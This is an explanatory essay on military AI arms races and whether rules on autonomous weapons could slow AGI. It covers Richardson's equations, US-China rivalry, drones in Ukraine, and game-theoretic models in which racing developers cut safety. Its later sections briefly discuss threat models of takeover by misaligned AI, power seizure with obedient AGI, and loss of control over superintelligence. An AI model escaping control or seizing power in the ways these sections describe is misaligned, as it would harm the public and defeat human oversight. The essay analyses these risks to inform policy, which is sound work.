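# Arms races in military AI, and whether regulating narrow military AI could slow the development of AGI

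## The three questions and the terms they need

A military AI arms race is a competition in which states build artificial intelligence into weapons, targeting and command, each largely because its rivals do. Most writing on the subject focuses on the dangers of war, such as harm to civilians or a crisis that moves too fast for anyone to stop. The competition is also relevant to a different worry, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most intellectual work.

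Someone who wants AGI to arrive more slowly, so that researchers have longer to learn how to make it safe, may see no realistic way to regulate it directly, because the companies and states pursuing it expect to gain too much from it. But diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and many governments want a treaty. If armies contribute substantially to AI progress, a weapons treaty might slow the rest of the field too. It might also do nothing, if the research that leads to AGI happens in company data centres that have little to do with weapons. Campaigning for the treaty could even backfire, since people who warn of an arms race may persuade ministers that they are in one and need to develop AI faster.

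Her puzzle contains three questions. Does military competition speed up the development of AGI? Do public warnings about an arms race restrain it or intensify it? And could rules on autonomous weapons and other narrow military systems indirectly slow the development of AGI?

### Weapons, software and general AI

Narrow military AI is AI for one or a few military tasks. A typical example is the guidance software on a small attack drone. The pilot selects a vehicle on a screen, and an image-recognition program keeps the drone on course toward it after the radio link fails.

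An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, movement, shape or a radar echo. The weapon compares the reading with a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who activated it therefore does not know in advance exactly what, when or where it will strike. A standard example is the close-in weapon system on a warship, a gun that finds and fires on incoming missiles by itself, usually while an operator watches and can stop it.

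By this definition, the drone with the image-recognition program is a weapon that contains AI but not an autonomous weapon, because a human chose the vehicle. The ICRC excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigating or in "locking on" to a target that a person has already picked. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. A landmine qualifies because, once a soldier has armed it, a footstep sets it off. Air-defence systems can qualify too, and the ICRC notes in a separate explainer that they generally run on simple, rule-based software.

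Official definitions are similar. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari compares the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy with the ICRC's wording and the draft from the main diplomatic forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its parties decide by consensus. Its expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), which was revised as talks went on, characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This wording does not mention AI. According to a UN transcript of the group's last session, in September 2026, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered but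 did not adopt proposals to use its design purpose or primary function. The parties to the convention have since agreed to two more years of talks, Anews reported in November, but the legal force of any result is still undecided.

A rule based on these definitions would govern one step in the use of force, the choice of target. It could cover a mine with no computer in it without covering most of the AI an army uses.

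A treaty on autonomous weapons could leave out much of military AI, including decision-support systems, which recommend targets, plans or actions to a human who formally decides. The ICRC gives the example of software for "weaponeering", or matching a munition and a method of attack to a target, which might recommend the option likely to do least harm to nearby civilians. While a human makes the decision, the ICRC does not class such a system as an autonomous weapon. The legal categories remain distinct even though the difference can shrink in practice. People under time pressure tend to trust what a machine proposes, which psychologists call automation bias, and an officer who approves every recommendation adds little to the decision.

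Other military AI is even further from being a weapon. The ICRC's list includes logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis and cyber operations. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017, was a clear example of narrow military AI that did not fire weapons. It began by using machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video.

Developers in a different branch of the field train general-purpose models for a wide range of tasks, and users can adapt them to civilian or military work. A large language model like those behind ChatGPT can draft a contract, find a fault in a computer program and summarise intelligence reports. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and several of the companies that make them say that AGI is their aim.

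No system is universally accepted as an example of AGI. The term marks a threshold of general capability, which a single system might reach by doing the work of a tax lawyer, a chemist and a staff officer as well as competent people do. Experts disagree about where the threshold lies, so it is more useful to ask how fast general capability grows than to argue about when it becomes AGI.

In the strict sense, an "arms race" is a competition in which each side builds up its weapons largely because the other does, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. If a state buys drones because it is short of soldiers, and would buy them whatever its neighbours did, it is building up its weapons without being in a race. The distinction matters for treaties because a mutual limit can remove the reason for a build-up only if that reason is the rival's own build-up. Many writers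 use the phrase more loosely, for any contest over AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND and Perry World House, 2025), a collection of papers on the rivalry between the United States and China, discusses a race for AGI, which is not in itself a weapon.

### Tomasik's essay of 2013

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes mostly on ethics and reducing suffering, brought several of these concerns together early on in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). At the time, most people would have named image classification and web search as the successes of AI. He finished the first version in December 2013 and last revised the essay in February 2016.

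He thought governments would probably end up in control of AGI. He reasoned that because AI affected national security, a competent military would not leave such research in private hands indefinitely. He expected the US military to confiscate the project from Google or Facebook at some point, unless it was already ahead of them in secret. (In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the version on the discussion site LessWrong, the companies are Google and Goldman Sachs.) He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the US government could produce breakthroughs when it tried. He allowed for exceptions if capability leapt so suddenly that no government saw it coming, or if developers stayed hidden or fled to a country that would shelter them.

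Some of Tomasik's readers on LessWrong doubted the premise. One suggested that governments might overlook AGI until it was too late. Another expected most top engineers to prefer working for Google at $150,000 a year to working for the US government at $200,000. So far the evidence favors the doubters, since private companies build the frontier models. Tomasik's fallback, that governments would "at least partner closely with Google", is harder to dismiss.

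Tomasik's main worry in the essay was that hostility between states would make AGI more dangerous. A team in a race will skimp on safety to improve its odds of winning, and a frightened government is more inclined to use AI as a weapon. He called the net effect on the speed of development unclear. He wrote that arms races generally speed up innovation. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that competing teams could not share what they learned about controlling AI, and Tomasik added that they would not share what they learned about building it either, which would slow them down.

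He thought robotics in general was "a reasonable candidate" for where AGI would first emerge, because robots needed clear goals and an ability to act in the world. He also thought military demand was one of the most likely causes of a race to build robots. This is a weaker claim than saying that AGI will develop from weapons.

A friend raised the question about publicity, fearing that talk of an AI arms race would lead governments to start one earlier. Tomasik's gut feeling was that the danger was small, but he took it seriously enough to have two private conversations before posting the essay.

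Tomasik did not propose slowing AGI through rules on autonomous weapons, although parts of that idea appear in his text. He quoted John McGinnis, a law professor who in 2010 had considered a global agreement on "AI-driven weaponry". McGinnis thought this was the only realistic alternative to one country giving up the technology alone, but he considered it hopeless because states prize such weapons and no international institution could verify a ban. Tomasik also quoted Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no arms-control agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue. Greenwood later rated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles more highly, but in Tomasik's summary even that treaty limited one application of a known technology, not technological development. Tomasik was more hopeful in a passage on nanotechnology, where he described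 agreements such as the ban on chemical weapons as precedents that can extend "to more and more domains".

Later writers made the link to AGI by suggesting that rules on autonomous weapons could be a first stage in governing more general systems, giving states some practice before the stakes rose. Tomasik also did not argue that limits on narrow military systems would slow general AI by cutting its funding. He raised the questions about rivalry and publicity, but the question about weapons rules, as people now ask it, comes mostly from the later writers.

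### What would have to be true

Together, the questions describe a causal chain in which military rivalry speeds up the development of general AI, publicity strengthens the rivalry, and weapons rules slow that development, either by weakening the rivalry or by preparing the way for other rules. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

Military rivalry speeds up AGI only if it adds something that commerce would not have supplied anyway. If companies already spend as much on general-purpose models as investors, chip factories and power stations allow, a defence contract adds little. The extra spending also has to be useful for AGI. Money for drone guidance may produce a better drone but nothing that a language model can use, whereas money for chips, data centres or general-purpose models also helps AGI development. Finally, the extra spending has to speed up progress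 more than secrecy slows it, which was Tomasik's point about rivals who stop sharing what they know.

A shorter version of the claim leaves out narrow systems. Governments might race for AGI itself because they believe, as Tomasik did, that whoever builds it first could take over the world. Competition over drones would then matter much less than whether leaders hold this belief and act on it.

Publicity can feed the rivalry only if the people who set budgets hear the warnings, are persuaded of something they did not already believe, and respond by building rather than negotiating. A general staff that has spent years studying a rival's drones learns little from an open letter, but a minister who has never thought about AGI might learn a great deal. A true warning that does harm by spreading is what Bostrom named an information hazard. Publicity can restrain the rivalry only if leaders on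 both sides become convinced that the race itself endangers them, and each side has some reason to think the other is convinced too. The same warning could have both effects if it frightened a legislature into paying for more drones and a foreign ministry into opening talks.

Weapons rules could slow AGI by reducing funding and demand for AI, but only under four conditions. The states with the largest programmes would have to accept the rules and follow them. The rules would have to reduce work on AI, not just require a human to approve each target the same software proposes. The money and engineers they freed would have to go somewhere other than decision-support systems or general-purpose models. Such a shift from restricted to unrestricted technology is called displacement. Most importantly, military rivalry would have to be speeding up AGI already, since otherwise restricting military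 AI would not slow it.

The argument from precedent does not depend on that last condition. Even if military programmes had never sped up general AI, negotiators might learn how to define and verify limits on software, and governments might get used to the idea that some kinds of AI are off limits. But states would have to comply with the treaty, since they would learn the opposite lesson from one they evaded or ignored. The same methods would also have to carry over from weapons in the field to the training of models in data centres, where there may be no weapon to inspect.

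The argument from money and demand implies that the more military AI contributes to general AI, the more a treaty could slow AGI. But a powerful state would also give up more by signing, so the governments whose restraint would matter most would have the strongest reasons to refuse.

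## How military competition in AI feeds itself

A state can buy weapons only to protect itself and still leave both itself and its neighbour worse off. Suppose country A cannot be sure what country B intends, so it builds attack drones as a precaution. B can see the drones but not A's motive, and the same drones would be useful in an invasion. B therefore builds its own drones, along with missiles that could reach A's factories. A now has a better-armed neighbour, takes this as a sign of hostility, and builds more. The cycle can continue even if neither government wants a war.

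Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, applies the idea to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses the standard definition from Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 that many of the means by which a state tries to become more secure make others less secure. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival feel less secure is not obviously bad, because the rival may also become less inclined to attack. Arming can therefore be the right choice even when the rival is sure to respond.

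The harm comes from how each country responds to the other. Both may spend heavily and end up poorer, with the same balance of power. Or they may introduce a weapon that makes war worse for everyone. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and the weapons increased suffering on both sides without giving either a great advantage.

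### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who made his name in the mathematics of weather, began putting this cycle into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the armaments of the two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those armaments grow or shrink. The first country builds faster the more its rival has, and the reaction coefficient k measures how much faster. The term −ax is the slowing effect of cost, since a country that already has a large arsenal finds it harder to pay for more. The constant g is a grievance, such as a lost province, which would lead the country to arm even against a rival with no weapons; a negative g means goodwill. The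 second country has its own reaction coefficient l, cost coefficient b and grievance h.

The build-up stops when both rates are zero. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a and the second gives y = (lx + h)/b. Substituting the second into the first gives the level at which the first country settles:

x* = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl)

The second country's level is y* = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). The countries move towards these levels only if the product of the two drags, ab, exceeds the product of the two reaction coefficients, kl. If kl is larger and both countries have grievances, they arm without limit.

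Suppose that a, b, g and h all equal 1, and that k = l = 0.5. Each country wants one unit of arms because of its grievance. It wants another half unit because the rival has one, a quarter because the rival has added a half, and so on. Each side therefore settles at 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 units. With k = l = 0.9, the additions shrink more slowly and each side settles at 10. With k = l = 1.1, each addition is larger than the one before, so armaments grow without limit. The table shows how each country's armaments grow if both start with none.

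| Reaction coefficient (k = l) | After 1 unit of time | After 5 | After 20 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 63.9 | none |

At the start, a race that will level off looks almost the same as one that will not.

Making states react slightly less strongly to each other's weapons can lower arms levels more than reducing their grievances. In the case where both sides settle at 10, the level falls to 9 if diplomats resolve a tenth of each country's grievance, but to about 5.3 if each country reacts a tenth less strongly. When the coefficients are 1.1, removing the grievances entirely would not stop the race, because each country would still be reacting to the weapons the other already has. One country could stop it alone by reacting less strongly. If it lowered its coefficient to 0.8 while its rival's stayed at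 1.1, kl would fall to 0.88 and both would settle, although at the high levels of 15 for that country and 17.5 for its rival.

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's suspicion that much of what people blame on "aggressive intentions" is really defensiveness, which belongs to the reaction terms k and l rather than the grievance terms g and h. Even two countries with no grievances can race if they react strongly and start with large arsenals. Richardson also noted that mutual disarmament does not last if grievances remain, because both countries start to build again from zero. A treaty that scraps weapons once, without changing how the parties react or what they resent, therefore only restarts the buildup from a lower level.

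Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He subtracted each bloc's exports to the other from its defence budget, because he thought trade offset a threat, and he assumed that exports stayed constant and that both blocs had the same coefficients. Under these assumptions, the model predicts that the yearly increase in the combined budget rises linearly with the size of that budget. From 1909 to 1913 the four countries' combined spending went from £199.2 million to £289.0 million, and the four yearly increases lie very close to a line. Its slope, about 0.73 a year, is an estimate of k − a. In the model, a positive slope means that the blocs' reaction to each other outweighed the restraining effect of cost, so spending would grow without limit.

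Four data points are not much evidence, though, and other explanations fit them as well. Smith points out that budgets can grow exponentially because arms makers and ministries at home push them up, whatever other countries do, or because both countries are responding to a third. Most surveys of later work have found only limited evidence that military spending follows stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better, but the pattern in their spending from 1962 to 1997 appears to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are more useful for working out what could make a competition escalate out of control than for predicting that it will.

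They also cover only two countries, while military AI involves more. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair would be stable alone. Suppose each country has a drag of 1 and reacts to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.6. Any two of them alone would reach a stable level of arms. With all three, each country reacts to two rivals, and its total reaction of 1.2 exceeds its drag, so all three arm without limit.

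### Why AI is harder to settle than warships

In one version of Richardson's model, a country reacts only to the gap between its rival's arsenal and its own, and the buildup always levels off. He rejected this version as a full description because arms races do happen, but it suggests that countries could compete more safely by aiming for a fixed ratio of arms and stopping there. Before the First World War, for example, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, a rule the Admiralty could follow because it could count battleships.

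Military AI is harder to compare than conventional weapons. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that a government can compare numbers of aircraft, ships and tanks, but has no good way, short of fighting, to learn whether its swarming algorithm is better than its rival's. Inspecting a drone from the outside reveals little about what its software can do. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Elsa Kania (2020) also found it difficult to evaluate how sophisticated China's "intelligentized" weapons were, although China's neighbours and competitors were already intensely concerned about them.

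A government that cannot observe its rival's capability has to react to an estimate. If both countries in the worked example have a true reaction coefficient of 0.5 but overestimate each other's arms by 80%, they will behave as if the coefficient were 0.9, and their arms will settle at 10 instead of 2. If each overestimates by 120%, their arms will grow without limit. A government could also underestimate its rival and do too little, so secrecy does not always make a race worse. The United States and China, however, seem more likely to overestimate each other. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of Chinese military writing, contrasts the claim in American headlines that China has won the AI race with Chinese authors' descriptions of their own army as lagging, so at least one side is overestimating the other.

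Software also changes faster than battleships, which take years to build and give rivals time to watch and plan a response. A developer can update thousands of drones at once, so last year's intelligence may no longer describe how they work. Engineers may also make a limit on capability obsolete before negotiators agree on it.

The third difficulty is that much of AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China tries to share advances between private companies, universities and the armed forces. A foreign defence ministry that takes the policy seriously has reason to treat a Chinese search company's progress as part of China's military strength. Commercial success can then provoke a military response even if the armed forces had no part in it. Dual use also weakens the main restraint in Richardson's model, which is cost, because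 civilian customers pay for much of the research behind military AI, while a warship is funded entirely by taxpayers.

### China and the Third Offset

In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, introduced the Third Offset, a strategy for keeping the American military ahead of its rivals through technologies such as AI, robotics and autonomous systems. Chinese officers and military academics followed it closely. Kania (2017) studied their response in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, using Chinese-language plans, articles and other public material. She found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) feared a "generational gap" between its capabilities and those of the United States. It had struggled to keep up with the earlier shift to information technology, and worried about a "technological surprise attack" if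 it fell behind again.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and the PLA responded by holding high-level seminars on what the match implied for command in war. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan included using AI in command decisions and defence equipment. Kania warned at the time that growing competition between the two countries could produce destabilising arms race dynamics.

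Chinese publications show a similar pattern over a longer period. *The US Factor* examined 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022, all from China's largest academic database and with "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Few appeared before 2015, but the number then grew rapidly. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. One author, from a state-owned electronics group, wrote that the Third Offset was meant to widen the American lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

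This looks like Richardson's reaction term, and the United States was responding to China too. By 2020 Will Roper, the US Air Force's chief buyer, was warning in *Wired* about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

The evidence has some gaps. Journal articles show what people were paying attention to, not what the army bought, and many of the authors worked in military institutes or defence companies that stood to benefit from more spending. The Third Offset, an American military strategy, and AlphaGo, a company's demonstration, also came close together, so the timing cannot show how much of the response was to each. Some of the pressure came from inside China. Kania notes that Li Yanhong, head of the search company Baidu, was promoting a national "China Brain" plan as early as 2015, and suggests that later policy may partly reflect such lobbying. Smith raised the same problem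 about the budgets of 1913, that growth from domestic causes can look just like growth from rivalry.

Some of China's response was imitation. Chinese writers treated the United States as a model as well as a threat, and outside analysts saw close similarities between China's 2017 plan and American AI strategy papers. But the PLA did not intend to copy everything. For instance, Kania thought it might use swarms to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. Richardson's equations cannot represent these choices because they track how much weaponry each side has, not what kind.

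### Drones from the war in Ukraine

The competition is easier to observe in Ukraine because the weapons are in use there. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) treats the war as the clearest example of a laboratory for military AI. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia Jetson computing modules, which let them recognise a target in the last phase of flight. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. According to the paper, the war has cut development cycles from years to months.

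The paper argues that wars like this one speed up the development and spread of military AI, and that this faster progress in turn feeds an arms race between great powers and makes war between them more likely. Kempkey and colleagues consider the evidence for the first step strong, but say the direction and size of the second effect are contested.

For the first step, they point to the exchange of technology and battlefield experience among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They cite an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian plant that builds Shahed drones, an Iranian design. Iran applies lessons from its drones' performance in Ukraine to systems it later passes to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

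The technology that has spread so far is fairly modest. The paper acknowledges that no one has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms. Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines, but that people still controlled most of them remotely and they did not really cooperate with one another.

The second step combines two separate claims. The first is that the war intensifies military competition elsewhere, which Kempkey and colleagues judge likely, since other militaries have moved money into autonomous systems and counter-drone defences. The second is that this competition raises the chance of a great-power war, an effect they call plausible but uncertain and possibly modest. Massed armoured attacks now suffer extremely heavy losses from cheap drones and constant surveillance, and weapons that favour the defender tend to make war less tempting.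 Whether military competition speeds up AI depends only on the first claim, because a race could drive years of investment without leading to a war.

Even the first claim is uncertain. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may be parallel modernisation, with little connection to any particular demonstration. In Richardson's model, such purchases would have little to do with ky, the term for a state's reaction to its rival's arms.

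### An arms race or a race to adopt

Scharre thinks that "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. He argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Countries that adopt it early may become richer and therefore stronger, as Britain and Germany did in the industrial revolution, and in the long run these civilian gains may matter more than any weapon.

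Scharre also applies a formal test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable states, caused by competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and growth in a race at more than 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. Scharre accepts that the United States and China may be the right kind of states for the test, but says their spending does not meet it. He put AI at roughly 0.7% of the American defence budget in his article and at about 1% in the 2025 interview. Private investment in AI is far larger, but he notes that most of it does not go into weapons, so including it would make the word "arms" even less accurate.

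He prefers to call it an adoption competition. He told Rodriguez that in past military revolutions, working out how to use a tank or an aeroplane mattered more than getting the technology first. Success in such a competition depends more on training, procurement and organisation than on research.

The spending test shows that AI is not driving total military budgets up, but it can be slow to detect a race. The combined budgets in Richardson's data grew by about 3% in 1910, 5% in 1911, 11% in 1912 and 21% in 1913, before adjusting for prices. This growth was not unusual by Wallace's standard until 1912, although Richardson's line fits the earlier years just as well. A small category within a budget can also grow very quickly without much effect on the total.

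Another reply is that governments act on what they believe. Chinese strategists read the Third Offset as an attempt to gain a military advantage and called for a response before knowing whether AI would exceed 1% of the Pentagon's budget. *The US Factor* warns that anxiety on both sides could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Scharre partly agrees. He thinks the perception of a race could lead militaries to cut corners on testing, and he advises governments not to claim that they are in one.

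Scharre also describes a competition that could escalate without abnormal spending. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. One army automates to gain a few seconds, its rival has to automate to keep up, and neither gains an advantage. Scharre compares this to the evolutionary arms races between predators and prey, and to high-frequency trading, in which automated systems have contributed to sudden market crashes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but armies have no regulator that can halt fighting in the same way.

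For a treaty, the size of the reaction coefficients matters more than whether the competition is called an arms race. The coefficients are small if states are adopting AI mostly for their own reasons rather than in response to rivals. China's response to the Third Offset suggests that the reaction between the United States and China is well above zero, but there is no reliable estimate of how strong it is, or how much of it is to weapons rather than to AI in general.

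## Why competitors cut safety, and when they would agree to stop

Richardson's equations leave out how carefully each country builds. A developer can finish sooner by skipping tests, but any resulting failure may harm people who had no part in the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions do nothing to reduce that risk.

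Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

### How a lead pays for safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader picks safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. The laggard therefore stays behind if

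s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can afford precautions up to Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. If it tries to be any safer, the laggard undercuts it. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, so the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

In an example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, both teams start at complete safety. The laggard cuts its safety level to just under 0.8 and pulls ahead, the leader cuts its own slightly to regain first place, and the laggard cuts again. They stop only when the laggard has no precautions left. The leader's safety level is then 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

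With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard stops cutting safety at 0.2, while the leader is at 0.4. Winning would give the laggard a 20% chance of success, worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because it gives a 40% chance of an outcome the laggard values at 0.5. The leader therefore wins with safety at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is now 60%. If enmity were 0.2 or lower, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

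Rivalry could therefore bring AGI forward without extra money, because everything the teams take out of safety goes into speed. But the model only ranks the teams, so it doesn't show whether the winner finishes a week or a decade earlier.

More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. If teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows everyone's capabilities, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race, so the leader has a smaller lead to give up for safety.

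### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result comes from comparing teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The range is the gap between the lowest and highest possible capability, so a wide range means skill matters more than cutting corners.

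| Range of capability | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams do not know where they stand. A small cut in safety helps a team only if the race is very close, but it adds risk in every race the team wins. A team that does not know where it stands has to weigh that risk against a small chance that the cut will matter. Once both teams know they are close, they know the cut will decide the race.

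Which of the other two columns is safer varies by row. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win if the range of capabilities is wide. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. Public knowledge can be safer when the range is narrow and enmity is low, as in the second row.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each team's capability is drawn independently from the same range, which every team knows. Teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities therefore guess correctly on average, unlike defence ministries that overestimate their rivals. The safest column also assumes that teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. That argument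 weakens as developers get closer to building it.

Keeping capabilities secret also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to make an agreement. The result is therefore weak support for secrecy, and it does not show whether public warnings change enmity itself.

### What a racer has to believe

People who want their country to race often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If work on alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) slows capability growth, a state that pauses to do more of it becomes less secure.

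The formula has no term for a catastrophe. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. A government that reasons this way will race, but only because it has ignored what may be the greatest danger of racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four premises that a racer needs:

- AGI is feasible soon.
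- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all other states.
- The country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

Racers often add that AGI would bring great benefits, that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that AI may soon accelerate its own development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that fit this view and then revise them three times. They use the numbers only to show which outcomes a state prefers.

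| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision accounts for several kinds of catastrophe, including a takeover by misaligned AI. Even if alignment were solved, someone could use obedient AGI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Racing also hurts safety research, because if developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. But a more dangerous race does not by itself give either side a reason to stop. The revised game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone is still worth 4 and joint restraint only 3.

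The second revision makes winning less attractive. The leader may need to be many generations ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and a rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres long before then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

Adding the gains from cooperation, such as joint safety research and common testing rules, turns the game into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side now prefers to hold back if the other does, but should still race if the other races. This last revision matters most and is the easiest to dispute, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely states are to cooperate on the scale required.

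### A race that defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that states face a trust dilemma over whether to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It reaches this conclusion even while accepting, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

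Under those assumptions, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the system was finished. If the rival could steal the research, it would have less reason to attack, but the leader would lose its lead. The leader could try to hide the project, though so much construction and electricity use would be hard to conceal. A rival might also decide not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to slow down for safety.

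A state that avoided war would face two further dangers. AI would probably have to improve very suddenly to overwhelm every army at once, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And if the state did control it, the few people in charge could use the same power against their own country's courts and legislature.

This argument works only against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage. Someone who thinks AI will spread gradually through the economy, as Scharre does, has less reason to race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish such a race from the more common American aim of staying generally ahead of China in technology.

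A government could also accept the whole argument and still race. In one example, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% chance, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it trusted Chinese restraint enough to put the chance of China building the system below 10%.

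In a trust dilemma, a state does not have to be certain that its rival will hold back. If the numbers in the last row of the payoff table were real quantities, a state should hold back whenever it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was at least one in three. If joint restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, that chance would have to be at least two in three. Katzke and Futerman use this relationship to argue that inspections can be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, as long as both sides have much to lose from a race.

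*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control of AI. Racers focus on being overtaken, but racing does not remove that danger because at most one side can win.

War could come before anyone built superintelligence. A race to build general AI would also speed up military AI. Leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis and would be less sure which side was stronger. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that still sounds like science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

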